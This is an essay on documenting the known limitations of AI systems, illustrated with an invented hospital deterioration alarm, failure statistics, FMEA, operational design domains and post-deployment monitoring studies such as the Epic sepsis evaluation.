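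The most neglected field in a register may be the one that records how staff can notice a failure. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) catalogue faults in gateways, the software that passes requests between applications and several suppliers' language models. They call a failure loud if ordinary monitoring detects it, as with a crash or an error code, and silent if every technical check passes but the content is wrong. A missed dialysis patient is a silent failure, because staff see no alarm, just as they would if none were needed. The entry therefore relies on a monthly comparison with intensive care transfers. After an incident, *AI Morbidity and Mortality* has reviewers record whether existing monitoring should have caught the event and, if so, why it didn't.

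The workaround is for people who cannot wait for retraining, such as the nurse on duty tonight. Naming an owner, preferably a person rather than a department, keeps everyone from assuming that a colleague is dealing with the problem.

The status shows which entries still need work. Closed entries should stay on the list because a later version can bring an old fault back. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, agrees in *AI System Documentation* (2024) that organisations should keep documentation for some years after a system is no longer used. The commenters it cites suggested three years or at least seven.

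A linked trigger covers the case in which the limitation gets worse. The review date is for limitations that nobody hears about, because the workaround may be working or the nurses may have stopped following it.

Having to fill in fourteen fields would deter most people from reporting anything. A nurse should be able to open an entry by filling in just two, the conditions and what went wrong, and leave the rest to the owner.

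### Untested, failed and prohibited

"Not recommended for patients under 18" could mean that somebody tried the alarm on children and it failed, that nobody has tried it on them, or that the provider forbids the use whatever the results. Documents often cover all three with a phrase such as "out of scope", so readers have to guess which one is meant.

The guess matters because each case calls for a different next step. An untested use needs a test, and a good result can justify removing the exclusion. A use that failed needs a changed system and another test. A prohibited use stays prohibited, even after a good test, until whoever prohibited it decides otherwise. Suppose the second hospital wants to use low scores to choose patients who could go home early. The provider might forbid this even if the scores predicted safe discharges fairly well, because each mistake would send a sick person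 home without care.

A hospital that mistakes "untested" for "failed" may withhold an alarm that would have worked. Mistaking "failed" for "untested" is worse, because someone then repeats a failed experiment, this time on patients.

If a system wasn't tested on something, the entry should say why. NIST's *Measure*, the testing chapter of its AI risk playbook, suggests that organisations document the risks they will not measure and justify the decision. "We had no children's records" is a good reason, and a children's hospital that reads it might offer some. "We expect no difference" is not a good reason, because it is only a prediction.

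The dialysis entry is a failure mode because dialysis patients are among the adults for whom the provider sells the alarm. If the hospital switches the alarm off for them, the entry becomes an exclusion, but it should keep the figure of 31 out of 50. Otherwise a new manager might assume that nobody had tested the alarm on dialysis patients and switch it back on to try it.

### What the numbers in an entry can support

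Testers often report that they saw no failures. How much this proves depends on how many times they tried. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

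p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A system with that rate would pass 300 trials in a row about one time in twenty. If it handled 10,000 requests a day, about 100 would fail. This limit comes from dividing three by the number of trials, a shortcut that gives slightly high figures for small samples. After ten clean trials it gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%, and either figure leaves the use much closer to untested than to safe.

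The trials must be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Kelly and colleagues found evidence that language models' errors cluster on particular questions. If a tester asks 75 questions in four wordings each and the wording doesn't affect success, the 300 trials carry no more information than 75, and the bound is 4%. Similarly, 300 scores from ten patients provide little information about an eleventh patient. The bound also doesn't extend to conditions outside the test, so 300 trials on adults without a failure don't change the entry on children.

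When a test does produce failures, the entry needs an interval. NIST lists confidence intervals among the standard ways to document how much a system's results vary. For 31 detections in 50 patients, the usual approximation is

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) = 0.62 ± 0.1345,

or roughly 49% to 75%. All of this range lies below the advertised 80%, which is good evidence that the alarm does worse on dialysis patients. The range is still too wide to show how much worse. Getting within five percentage points either way would take about 360 deteriorating dialysis patients, and one hospital might wait years for them.

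The owner should also record how many groups the testers examined before they found this one, because anyone who checks enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. If the alarm's true sensitivity for dialysis patients were 80%, it would detect 31 or fewer of 50 only about once in 400 tests. Testers who checked 20 such groups would see a result this poor in at least one of them about 5% of the time. The dialysis result would therefore probably still be evidence of a real weakness after a broad search, but a result of 36 out of 50 would not.

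Incident reports can prove that a failure mode exists, but estimating how often it occurs also requires a count of uses. *The Agent Incident Registry* gives no failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident when the reported ones failed.

### Hazard logs and failure mode and effects analysis

None of these fields is new. Safety engineers have long kept hazard logs, which list the conditions that could lead to harm and what people have done about each. Since 2009 the English health service has had two standards for health software, one for manufacturers and one for the organisations that use it. Suppliers must submit a hazard log that includes a close equivalent of the status field. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps.

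Having two standards suits AI systems well because the provider knows what was in the training data and the hospital knows which wards take teenagers, so neither could write the whole register alone. The current versions of the standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports on 11 focus groups held in 2025, all of which named AI governance as a critical gap. They also wanted stronger monitoring after installation.

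The columns for severity, frequency and noticing come from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method with roots in American military work on munitions in the 1940s. A team maps a process step by step and lists the ways in which each step could fail, with causes and effects. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number:

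RPN = S × O × D

The team deals with the highest numbers first, which can put a less serious failure ahead of a potentially fatal one. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to spot scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, so the team would deal with it after a middling failure that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that multiplying the scores makes no sense because they are ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product doesn't measure anything in particular. Small disagreements about a score can also change the product by very different amounts. With severity listed first, failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192. Raising the first failure's severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points, while raising the second's from 8 to 9 adds only 24, so an argument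 about a minor failure can change the ranking more than one about a deadly failure.

An occurrence score can also fail to separate a problem in an AI system from its ordinary performance. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which also questions the multiplication, uses a scale that runs from "failure unlikely", below 0.01%, to "failures inevitable", above 5%. The hypothetical alarm ordinarily misses 20% of deteriorating patients, and it misses 38% of those on dialysis. Both rates are above 5%, so they get the same top score.

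Carmakers have stopped using the product. The German and American industry bodies replaced it in their joint handbook with an "action priority", according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). The trade magazine Quality Digest describes this as a matrix that gives severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. The old number is still used elsewhere, for instance in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*. A register doesn't need it, because it can use real rates, which can legitimately be multiplied to give a number people can understand and argue about. If the alarm misses 38 of every 100 deteriorating dialysis patients and nurses spot half of those on their rounds, 19 patients go unnoticed.

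Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more fundamentally that FMEA was developed around hardware, in which parts wear out at random and at known average rates. Software fails systematically, so the same circumstances produce the same failure until someone changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that FMEA is unsuitable for AI and recommends methods that examine the whole system. This is a strong argument against borrowing failure rates and scores from hardware. It is also a good argument for the conditions field, because a register can describe a failure that recurs under the same circumstances. The FMEA practice of asking how each step could fail, and who would notice, still seems worth keeping.

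Imagining failures in advance will not find all of them, so a register written entirely in a meeting room will have gaps. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse what could go wrong in the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The sample is small, and hospital staff do not report every error, but the comparison still shows that experienced people can overlook a failure as simple as a patient not getting the drug.

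Programmers instead keep lists of faults that people have already encountered. Public issue trackers hold thousands of them, each with a number, an owner and a status. Pandey and Singh searched the trackers of three gateways and found that developers file, patch and close each bug in isolation, so different teams keep rediscovering the same fault under different names. Trackers also miss silent failures, because people can't report faults they haven't noticed. A register needs both the meeting and the bug reports as sources.

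### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles document each vehicle's operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including weather, place, time of day and type of road. The glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that works only in slow traffic on controlled-access freeways, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

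An exclusion list allows anything it does not name, including uses nobody thought to forbid. A design domain instead lists the conditions the system is designed for, and everything else is excluded. For the invented alarm, it might cover patients aged 18 or over, on an ordinary ward, with blood results less than 12 hours old. Children, maternity wards and patients whose blood sample went missing are then excluded without anyone having to remember to list them.

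According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, carmakers must show that the vehicle operates safely within its stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a driver. A warning in a manual would not meet this standard. The hospital can take the same approach wherever the patient record holds the necessary facts. The record includes the birth date, so the software can withhold a child's score, and it also includes the time of the last blood test. The record doesn't show whether nurses have begun to rely on the alarm and check less often, so a person still needs to watch for that.

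NIST also suggests that a system log the input and its own configuration whenever someone tries to use it outside its valid range. If the hospital's log showed 40 blocked scores for teenagers in a month, the owner of ALARM-001 would know that testing the system on teenagers was worth funding.

### When an entry is specific enough

Pandey and Singh admitted a failure to their catalogue only if it met three requirements. The report had to describe a specific failure under identifiable conditions, so "the model got worse" did not qualify. It also had to link to a lasting primary source that others could check, and the cause of the failure had to be fully understood. Their search of the trackers produced dozens of candidates, but only three met these requirements. They added two failures from their own stress tests.

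One of those two shows why it helps to record the exact condition under which a failure occurs. Their test software kept the histories of many conversations in one shared store. With five conversations running at once, nearly all kept their context. With 100, only about 28% did, because the conversations were overwriting one another, yet the software reported success on every request. A developer told only that the system "sometimes loses the thread" would have examined the language model, which was working properly, whereas "loses the thread when 100 conversations run at once" points to the shared store.

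A register should adopt the conditions on specificity and evidence but not the one on causes. Pandey and Singh's catalogue has a category for failures in the model's own behaviour, but it is empty because they found no report that met their standard, although complaints about such failures are common. They regard the gap as a finding about how hard these failures are to document. The gap is also to be expected if each entry needs a complete mechanism, which is rarely available for a large model. The dialysis entry would fail the same test. Dialysis lowers creatinine and potassium, so a deteriorating patient's blood can look as if it is improving. This might be the cause, but nobody has checked. A hospital that waited for proof would not record in its register that the system missed 19 of 50 patients.

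In its playbook's chapter on mapping risks, NIST advises organisations to document the settings and conditions outside a system's intended use, along with its upstream dependencies, such as other data and other AI systems. The chapter on testing also advises documenting the differences between where a system was tested and where it runs. The invented alarm depends on the laboratory's computer, so an entry about late blood results should name that computer and the delay at which the alarm's scores start to become less reliable.

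A simple way to test an entry is to give it and ten patient records to two nurses and see whether they pick out the same patients. "Dialysis in the past seven days" should pass, but "patients with kidney problems" would probably fail, since many old people's kidneys work poorly and the nurses may disagree about which of them to include.

### Models whose uses nobody can list

Unlike the alarm, which has one use, a general-purpose language model may draft a contract or explain a rash, and its provider cannot list all its uses, let alone test them. Khlaaf argues that without a defined operating envelope, the risks of such models are intractable to evaluate because there are too many applications. The standard on design domains, *Road Vehicles*, covers a similar case, a fully automated car. Because the car can go anywhere, a written description of its domain excludes nothing.

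Even a narrow domain contains too many situations to list completely. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, and proposes formal descriptions of the objects in a domain and their relationships so that tests can at least cover the essential scenarios. Traffic involves a limited set of elements, such as cars, pedestrians, signs and weather, but it is hard to see how to write an equivalent description for every question a person could type.

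Providers can document part of a failure without knowing how the system will be used, by describing the input that triggers it. "Misreads merged cells in scanned tables" applies to a bank, a hospital and a tax office, and the provider can test it without knowing who its users are. But the provider cannot fill in the severity or who is affected, because those depend on whether the table holds, for example, recipe quantities or chemotherapy doses.

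The deployer can fill in those fields because it has a particular use in mind. A hospital that adopts a language model to summarise discharge letters, for example, can define a domain (adult patients, letters in English, no scanned attachments), reuse the provider's relevant entries, and add its own severity ratings. Khlaaf similarly proposes defining a domain for the chosen application and assessing the risks within it. General forms may not be enough for this work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most documentation frameworks fit particular fields poorly and that datasheets, for instance, lack what is needed for medical data.

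This division works less well when people use a chatbot directly, because there is no deployer to write the second half of the register. The provider then has to decide which uses are common or dangerous enough to deserve their own entries, and for these it can do what the hospital does. All other uses remain untested, and the provider should state this in the register.

### Arguments against candour

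A company's lawyer could reasonably object to keeping a register. If a dialysis patient dies after the alarm stayed silent, entry ALARM-007 proves that the provider knew about the limitation. Without the register, the family's lawyer would find this harder to prove.

The entry is seldom the only proof that a company knew of a fault, though. There are also test results and the developers' messages about them. The entry adds the workaround, the date the hospitals learned of it and the progress of the repair, all of which a conscientious provider would want a judge to see. The register is most damaging to a company that records a fatal fault and then leaves it open for two years, and such a company deserves little sympathy. This argument is about incentives and does not show how courts treat such records. Some firms will decide that they are safer not knowing about faults and stop testing, but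 a legal duty to document would make that choice less appealing. For high-risk systems in Europe, a recital of the AI Act, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), already calls for up-to-date technical documentation that includes limitations.

A register can also help attackers, for example if an entry describes how a certain phrasing gets past a chatbot's safety filter. But only some entries carry this risk, and only in some of their fields. Nurses need to know that an alarm works badly for dialysis patients, and no one can do much harm with that knowledge. The provider can therefore keep a public version with the conditions, the consequences and the workaround, and a restricted version that adds the steps to reproduce the failure. NIST recommends both parts of this arrangement: a secure repository open to the people who need it, and notice of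 known limitations to those who acquire the system.

Companies may be tempted to move embarrassing information into the restricted version. NTIA notes that documentation may be subject to intellectual property protections, which gives companies another defensible reason to withhold it. A rule that restricts a field only if it would let someone cause the failure on purpose would help. Someone outside the sales department should decide which fields meet that test. The public version can also show how many entries have restricted parts, so that customers can ask about them.

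The hardest objection to answer is that a register turns into a disclaimer. A provider could list 200 limitations and have the hospital sign for them, and if a patient died, the nurse could be blamed for not knowing about one of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* acknowledges that documentation does not reduce risk directly. Most limitations sections for popular models on Hugging Face already contain a disclaimer.

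The owner and workaround fields are a partial defence, if people fill them in honestly. The owner has to be someone at the provider or the hospital who can change something, which excludes the nurse. "Users should exercise clinical judgement" is not a workaround, because nurses were already doing that. A workaround that the software carries out, such as withholding a child's score, is better than one that someone has to remember.

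Users will still have to work around some limitations themselves. The software could show "less reliable after dialysis" next to the score, but nurses have to take the extra observations. If the hospital adopts that workaround, it has to give the ward enough nurses to carry it out. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* has reviewers record a tool's approved use, its actual use, and whether the hospital could have fixed the problem itself or needed the vendor. Such a review can find that the nurse ignored the instruction. If it finds instead that she couldn't have followed it because she had 14 patients that night, the entry needs a different workaround.

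## How monitoring after deployment finds new limitations

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system and its effects after it goes into use. It should supply most of the new entries in a register of known limitations, but hospitals often find failures by chance. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts on medical AI for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Most could describe a model that had failed, and someone had nearly always noticed the failure by chance or through an improvised check. One computer scientist recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense.

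The table applies eight kinds of evidence to the invented hospital alarm. The delays are rough guesses.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed outcomes | Missed patients, false alarms | A day per patient, months for a reliable rate | Cases in which treatment changed the outcome |
| Graded samples of outputs | Scores or messages that a clinician can see are wrong | Days to weeks | Rare failures |
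| Fixed test records, run again | Changes in the system's behaviour | Hours | Changes in the patients |
| Statistics of inputs and scores | Older patients, missing blood results | Days to weeks | Whether the scores are still right |
| Complaints and overrides | Nuisance alarms, confusing messages | Hours, if staff report them | Patients for whom no alarm sounded |
| Outside researchers' reports | Failures the provider did not look for | Months to years | Anything outsiders cannot access |
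| Incident databases | Failures at other hospitals | Months, or never | Harm that nobody traced to the alarm |
| Analysis of usage logs | Uses nobody planned for | Days to weeks | What happened to the patient afterwards |

### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest account of these difficulties is NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. Rao and colleagues based it on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks that the system still does its job, and operational monitoring checks that its infrastructure keeps running. Human factors monitoring looks at how people and the system affect each other. The other three categories cover security, compliance with rules, and large-scale impacts on society. A hospital that measured only the accuracy of the invented alarm's scores would miss operational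 failures, such as a message reaching the nurse's phone an hour late, and human factors failures, such as the nurse no longer reading the messages.

Participants' most basic complaint was that they lacked agreed methods and trusted standards and tools, and often did not know what to measure. They also described poor sharing of information, partly because organisations have little incentive to report their own incidents. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", so even a team that notices a problem may not know how to respond. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. These are opinions from people with an interest in monitoring, so they cannot show how often each problem occurs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment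 Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper, cites a review consistent with their complaints, in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA came with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Counting what happened to the patients

Comparing a system's predictions with what happened gives the most direct evidence of its limitations. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did this for Epic's first sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the company's figures. At a cut-off of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations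 involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all hospitalisations. The model had the best chance of helping sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in good time, but it flagged only 183 of them.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about definitions. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to patients. Epic replied, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher cut-off would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses better. Epic is right about false positives, but a higher cut-off cannot catch any of the 1,709 missed cases and would probably add to them.

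Epic had released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time this study appeared. Michigan saw about 240 sepsis cases a month, enough to measure a sensitivity of 33% to within six percentage points. Any large hospital could therefore have found the problem in weeks by counting how many of its own sepsis cases the model caught. Each hospital would have needed its own count because results differed so much between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external evaluations of the first model in which AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

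Epic released a second version in 2022. When Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems, the old model kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It fell by at most 0.03 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The new model's AUROC also drops to between 0.75 and 0.86 if every score is judged by whether sepsis followed within four hours, instead of the model being judged once for the whole stay. This lower range is more relevant to a nurse who has just received an alert, because she needs to know how good that alert is.

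Outcomes for the invented alarm arrive within a day, but for many systems they take much longer. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a model that handles 300 cases a day while its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, falls from 0.78 to below 0.70. A simple detector catches the decline soon after it begins if outcomes are available instantly, but never catches it within the simulated period if they are delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health care. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This should work for failures that affect both, but a model could get worse at predicting deaths in the third week without getting worse at predicting deaths in the first.

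### When the alarm changes the outcome it predicts

An alarm is supposed to prompt treatment that keeps its predictions from coming true. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients on the invented ward would deteriorate without the alarm, and it flags 80 of them along with 320 who would have stayed stable. Nurses respond to the messages and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations.

| Per 1,000 patients | Scores computed silently | Messages sent and acted on |
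|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, stay stable | 320 | 360 |
| Not flagged, deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, stay stable | 580 | 580 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 20% | 10% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but a hospital that had set its minimum sensitivity at 75% would withdraw an alarm that was preventing 40 of every 100 deteriorations. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. In simulations by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, raising the share of treated patients by 16 percentage points made the apparent sensitivity about 40% lower, in relative terms, than the true figure, although the model had not changed.

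The error can also go the other way, when acting on a prediction helps make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a transplant patient with failing lungs. Doctors withhold ECMO because the chance is below 10%, and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. In the sepsis study, Wong and colleagues acknowledge a subtler version of this problem. Their definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help to create the case it predicted. A large distortion is less likely because they found no significant change in the number of sepsis cases after the new model was introduced, and the hospitals had already been using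 the old one.

Both errors could affect the invented alarm at once. Some of its messages prevent transfers to intensive care, while others may prompt a cautious doctor to transfer a patient who would have been fine on the ward, which makes the alarm look correct. The hospital cannot tell from the outcomes alone which effect is larger.

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the alarm's messages for randomly chosen patients and measure its performance on them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this gets harder to justify once staff rely on an alarm, because patients without it may receive less care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals, though such trials can take years, and by the end the patients and treatments may have changed. A hospital could also run the alarm silently for its first few months. This gives an undistorted baseline, but it delays the alarm's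 use, and the baseline becomes more dated every month.

Some remedies that look easier are less reliable. Tracking deaths on the ward shows whether patients are doing better, but a mild winter can change the number of deaths as much as an alarm can. Adding treatment to the model as an input can make its scores worse, because doctors treat the patients they are worried about. The model may then associate treatment with danger and raise the scores of patients whom the treatment is protecting.

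Ansari and colleagues propose to correct the arithmetic instead. The hospital adds the deteriorations that the alarm prevented back into the total:

sensitivity = 1 − (unflagged patients who deteriorate) / (all who deteriorate + deteriorations prevented)

For the invented ward, this is 1 − 20 / (60 + 40) = 80%, which is the true figure. The hospital can count the 20 and the 60, but it has to estimate the 40. Suppose it treated 100 of every 1,000 patients before the alarm and treats 300 now. If the treatment prevents deterioration in one in five recipients, the 200 extra treatments prevent 40 deteriorations.

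The weak point is the "one in five" estimate. To get it from ordinary records, the hospital must account for every reason that sicker patients are more likely to be treated, and it can never prove that it has. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, whereas the hypothetical alarm makes one every few minutes, and the evidence for the method so far comes from simulations. Still, the derivation suggests that a hospital can monitor the rate of deterioration among unflagged patients without a causal model. In the table, 20 of the 600 unflagged patients deteriorate whether or not the ward receives alerts. That rate stays undistorted as long as the alarm affects care only through its alerts. If nurses have begun to check unflagged patients less often, this assumption fails, but the hospital would want to know about a rising rate anyway.

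It also helps to record what staff did after each message. Balcarcel and colleagues note that if clinicians nearly always follow a model's advice, an apparent loss of accuracy may mean that the advice works.

### Whether a change in the inputs means a loss of accuracy

Developers can monitor a system's inputs and scores immediately, without waiting for outcomes. However, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that a shift in the data may not affect performance. This happens often enough in practice to matter.

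Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital system took between 2016 and 2020. Their model looked for 14 conditions. A drift detector compared samples from different months, using both the images and the model's outputs, and detected the arrival of Covid-19 after a delay. The model's average AUROC hardly changed over the same period. Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. For whoever keeps the register, it matters more that a drift alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen. Both conclusions are somewhat uncertain, because the "correct" answers came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them.

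The detector was also more sensitive to some changes than to others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With samples of 500 images, it never detected an increase in male patients, while with 4,000 it did so once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Other shifts do reduce a model's performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When the number of BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) changed at one hospital, the detector flagged the shift, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A team probably would not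 have anticipated this link between a heart test and neurological patients. However, the detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, another heart test.

An experiment by Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, helps to explain why a monitor's alarms don't always match losses in accuracy. They altered the numbers inside two X-ray models in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A monitor that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the outputs raised none. When they distorted the images in 30 ways, the internal monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. The average change in the output probabilities was the best guide to their main measure of lost accuracy, but another signal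 did better on some of the other measures. Neither model met the quality standard they had set in advance, so the ranking of signals might differ for better models.

Accuracy can also fall without any drift monitor detecting it. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, none of the input monitors reliably signaled the drop in precision.

A drift alarm should prompt a closer look. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, monitored a model that predicts hospitalisation from 48 inputs. The monitoring detected a shift in the values of LDH, an enzyme that laboratories measure in blood. Researchers then reran the model on records from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction. They concluded that a shift in a more influential input could have affected the scores, which implies that this one did little harm. Clalit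 learned that its model depended slightly on how a laboratory measured LDH. That dependence belongs in a register even though nothing went wrong.

Some newer methods are meant to estimate errors more directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models on new cases. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for radiology tools that signals low confidence in real time. Such methods can help reviewers find doubtful cases, but models trained on similar data may give the same wrong answer.

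### Graded samples and repeated tests

For some systems, no later data shows whether an output was correct. If a language model summarises discharge letters, for example, the hospital's records will not reveal that a summary left out an allergy. Someone has to compare a sample of the summaries with the original letters. This is the best way to find such failures, but it is slow and misses rare ones. If one summary in 1,000 omits an allergy, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing an example.

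A fixed sampling plan may also stop matching the patients, as Kore and colleagues warn. Suppose a hospital grades a system's outputs for 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the mix on the ward. If the ward now treats mostly women, and the system does worse on women, the monthly average will stay high even though overall performance has dropped. Grading with a second language model would allow far larger samples, and Rao and colleagues report that practitioners were asking how such automated graders should work alongside human ones. At a minimum, people should grade some of the same outputs to find errors the model misses.

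Running a fixed test set regularly helps separate changes in the system from changes in how it is used. The hospital keeps, say, 500 old patient records and runs them through the live alarm every month. The records are the same each time, so if the scores change, the system has changed, possibly through an update that nobody announced. The records should enter through the ordinary data feed, because a test that loads them straight into the model would miss a fault in the connection to the laboratory. With a language model, the hospital has to repeat each test several times, or it will mistake ordinary variation in the outputs for a change in the system.

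The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, has proposed periodic retesting of deployed medical AI in which the hospital would not see the maker's code and the maker would not see patient data. Devices with stable results would be retested less and less often. That is reasonable for a device that stays the same, but a long record of stable results is weak evidence of how a device will perform after an update.

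### Complaints, outside reports and incident databases

Nurses often notice that something is wrong before it shows up in any statistic. Owens and colleagues found that much of the existing monitoring depends on clinical staff who see a tool malfunction and tell its developers. Overrides, where a nurse dismisses an alert, can also point to problems, and software can count them. But an override only shows that the nurse disagreed or was already dealing with the patient. And when a tool fails to raise an alert, there is nothing to override, so these counts don't include the most dangerous failures.

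Asking users directly has its own bias. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Others never report a problem because they do not know they can. Complaints may therefore double because the system got worse, or because the "report a problem" button became easier to find.

Outside researchers can find limitations that a provider did not look for, as the Michigan team did, but they need access to the system and somewhere to report what they find. Security flaws have an established process, in which the researcher tells the company privately and publishes after it has had time to fix the flaw. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, found that companies that control access to their models use uniform processes of this kind for software security. The process suits flaws in a model's behaviour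 less well. Participants in the NIST workshops did not know where to report such flaws, and Rao and colleagues cite research that found no central body to receive the reports. A researcher who discovers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin may find several reporting forms, none designed for that kind of problem.

Incident databases let one hospital learn from another's failure. Public examples include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Each database applies its own criteria, so their totals are not comparable, and participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Newspapers may report that a chatbot told a man something spectacular, but they probably won't report that a deterioration alarm misses a few more dialysis patients each month. Databases of single events are also poorly suited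 to recording small harms spread across thousands of people, none of whom could show that the system caused them.

### Usage logs, privacy and divided knowledge

Logs of what people ask a system can show uses that nobody planned for. These may be the most important thing to discover about a general-purpose language model, since its provider cannot list them beforehand. Because people tell chatbots private things, Clio, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, reports patterns across many conversations instead of individual ones. Its developers acknowledge, in passages that Rao and colleagues quote, that it cannot determine for certain what a user intended or observe the full effects on society. They also doubt that its findings apply to other companies' systems.

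Protecting privacy often removes the detail a register needs. Hospital researchers commonly withhold small counts so that nobody can identify a patient. Subasri and colleagues, for example, suppressed counts of 10 or fewer. Under that rule, the published figures would omit a new failure mode that had affected eight people. Analysts inside the hospital can work with the full data, but outsiders would depend on them for a warning.

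Logs also don't cover use outside the systems that keep them. Participants told NIST that employees use AI tools at work through personal accounts, which their employer cannot monitor. Logs cover even less when anyone can download a model, because each copy runs on somebody else's computers. One participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

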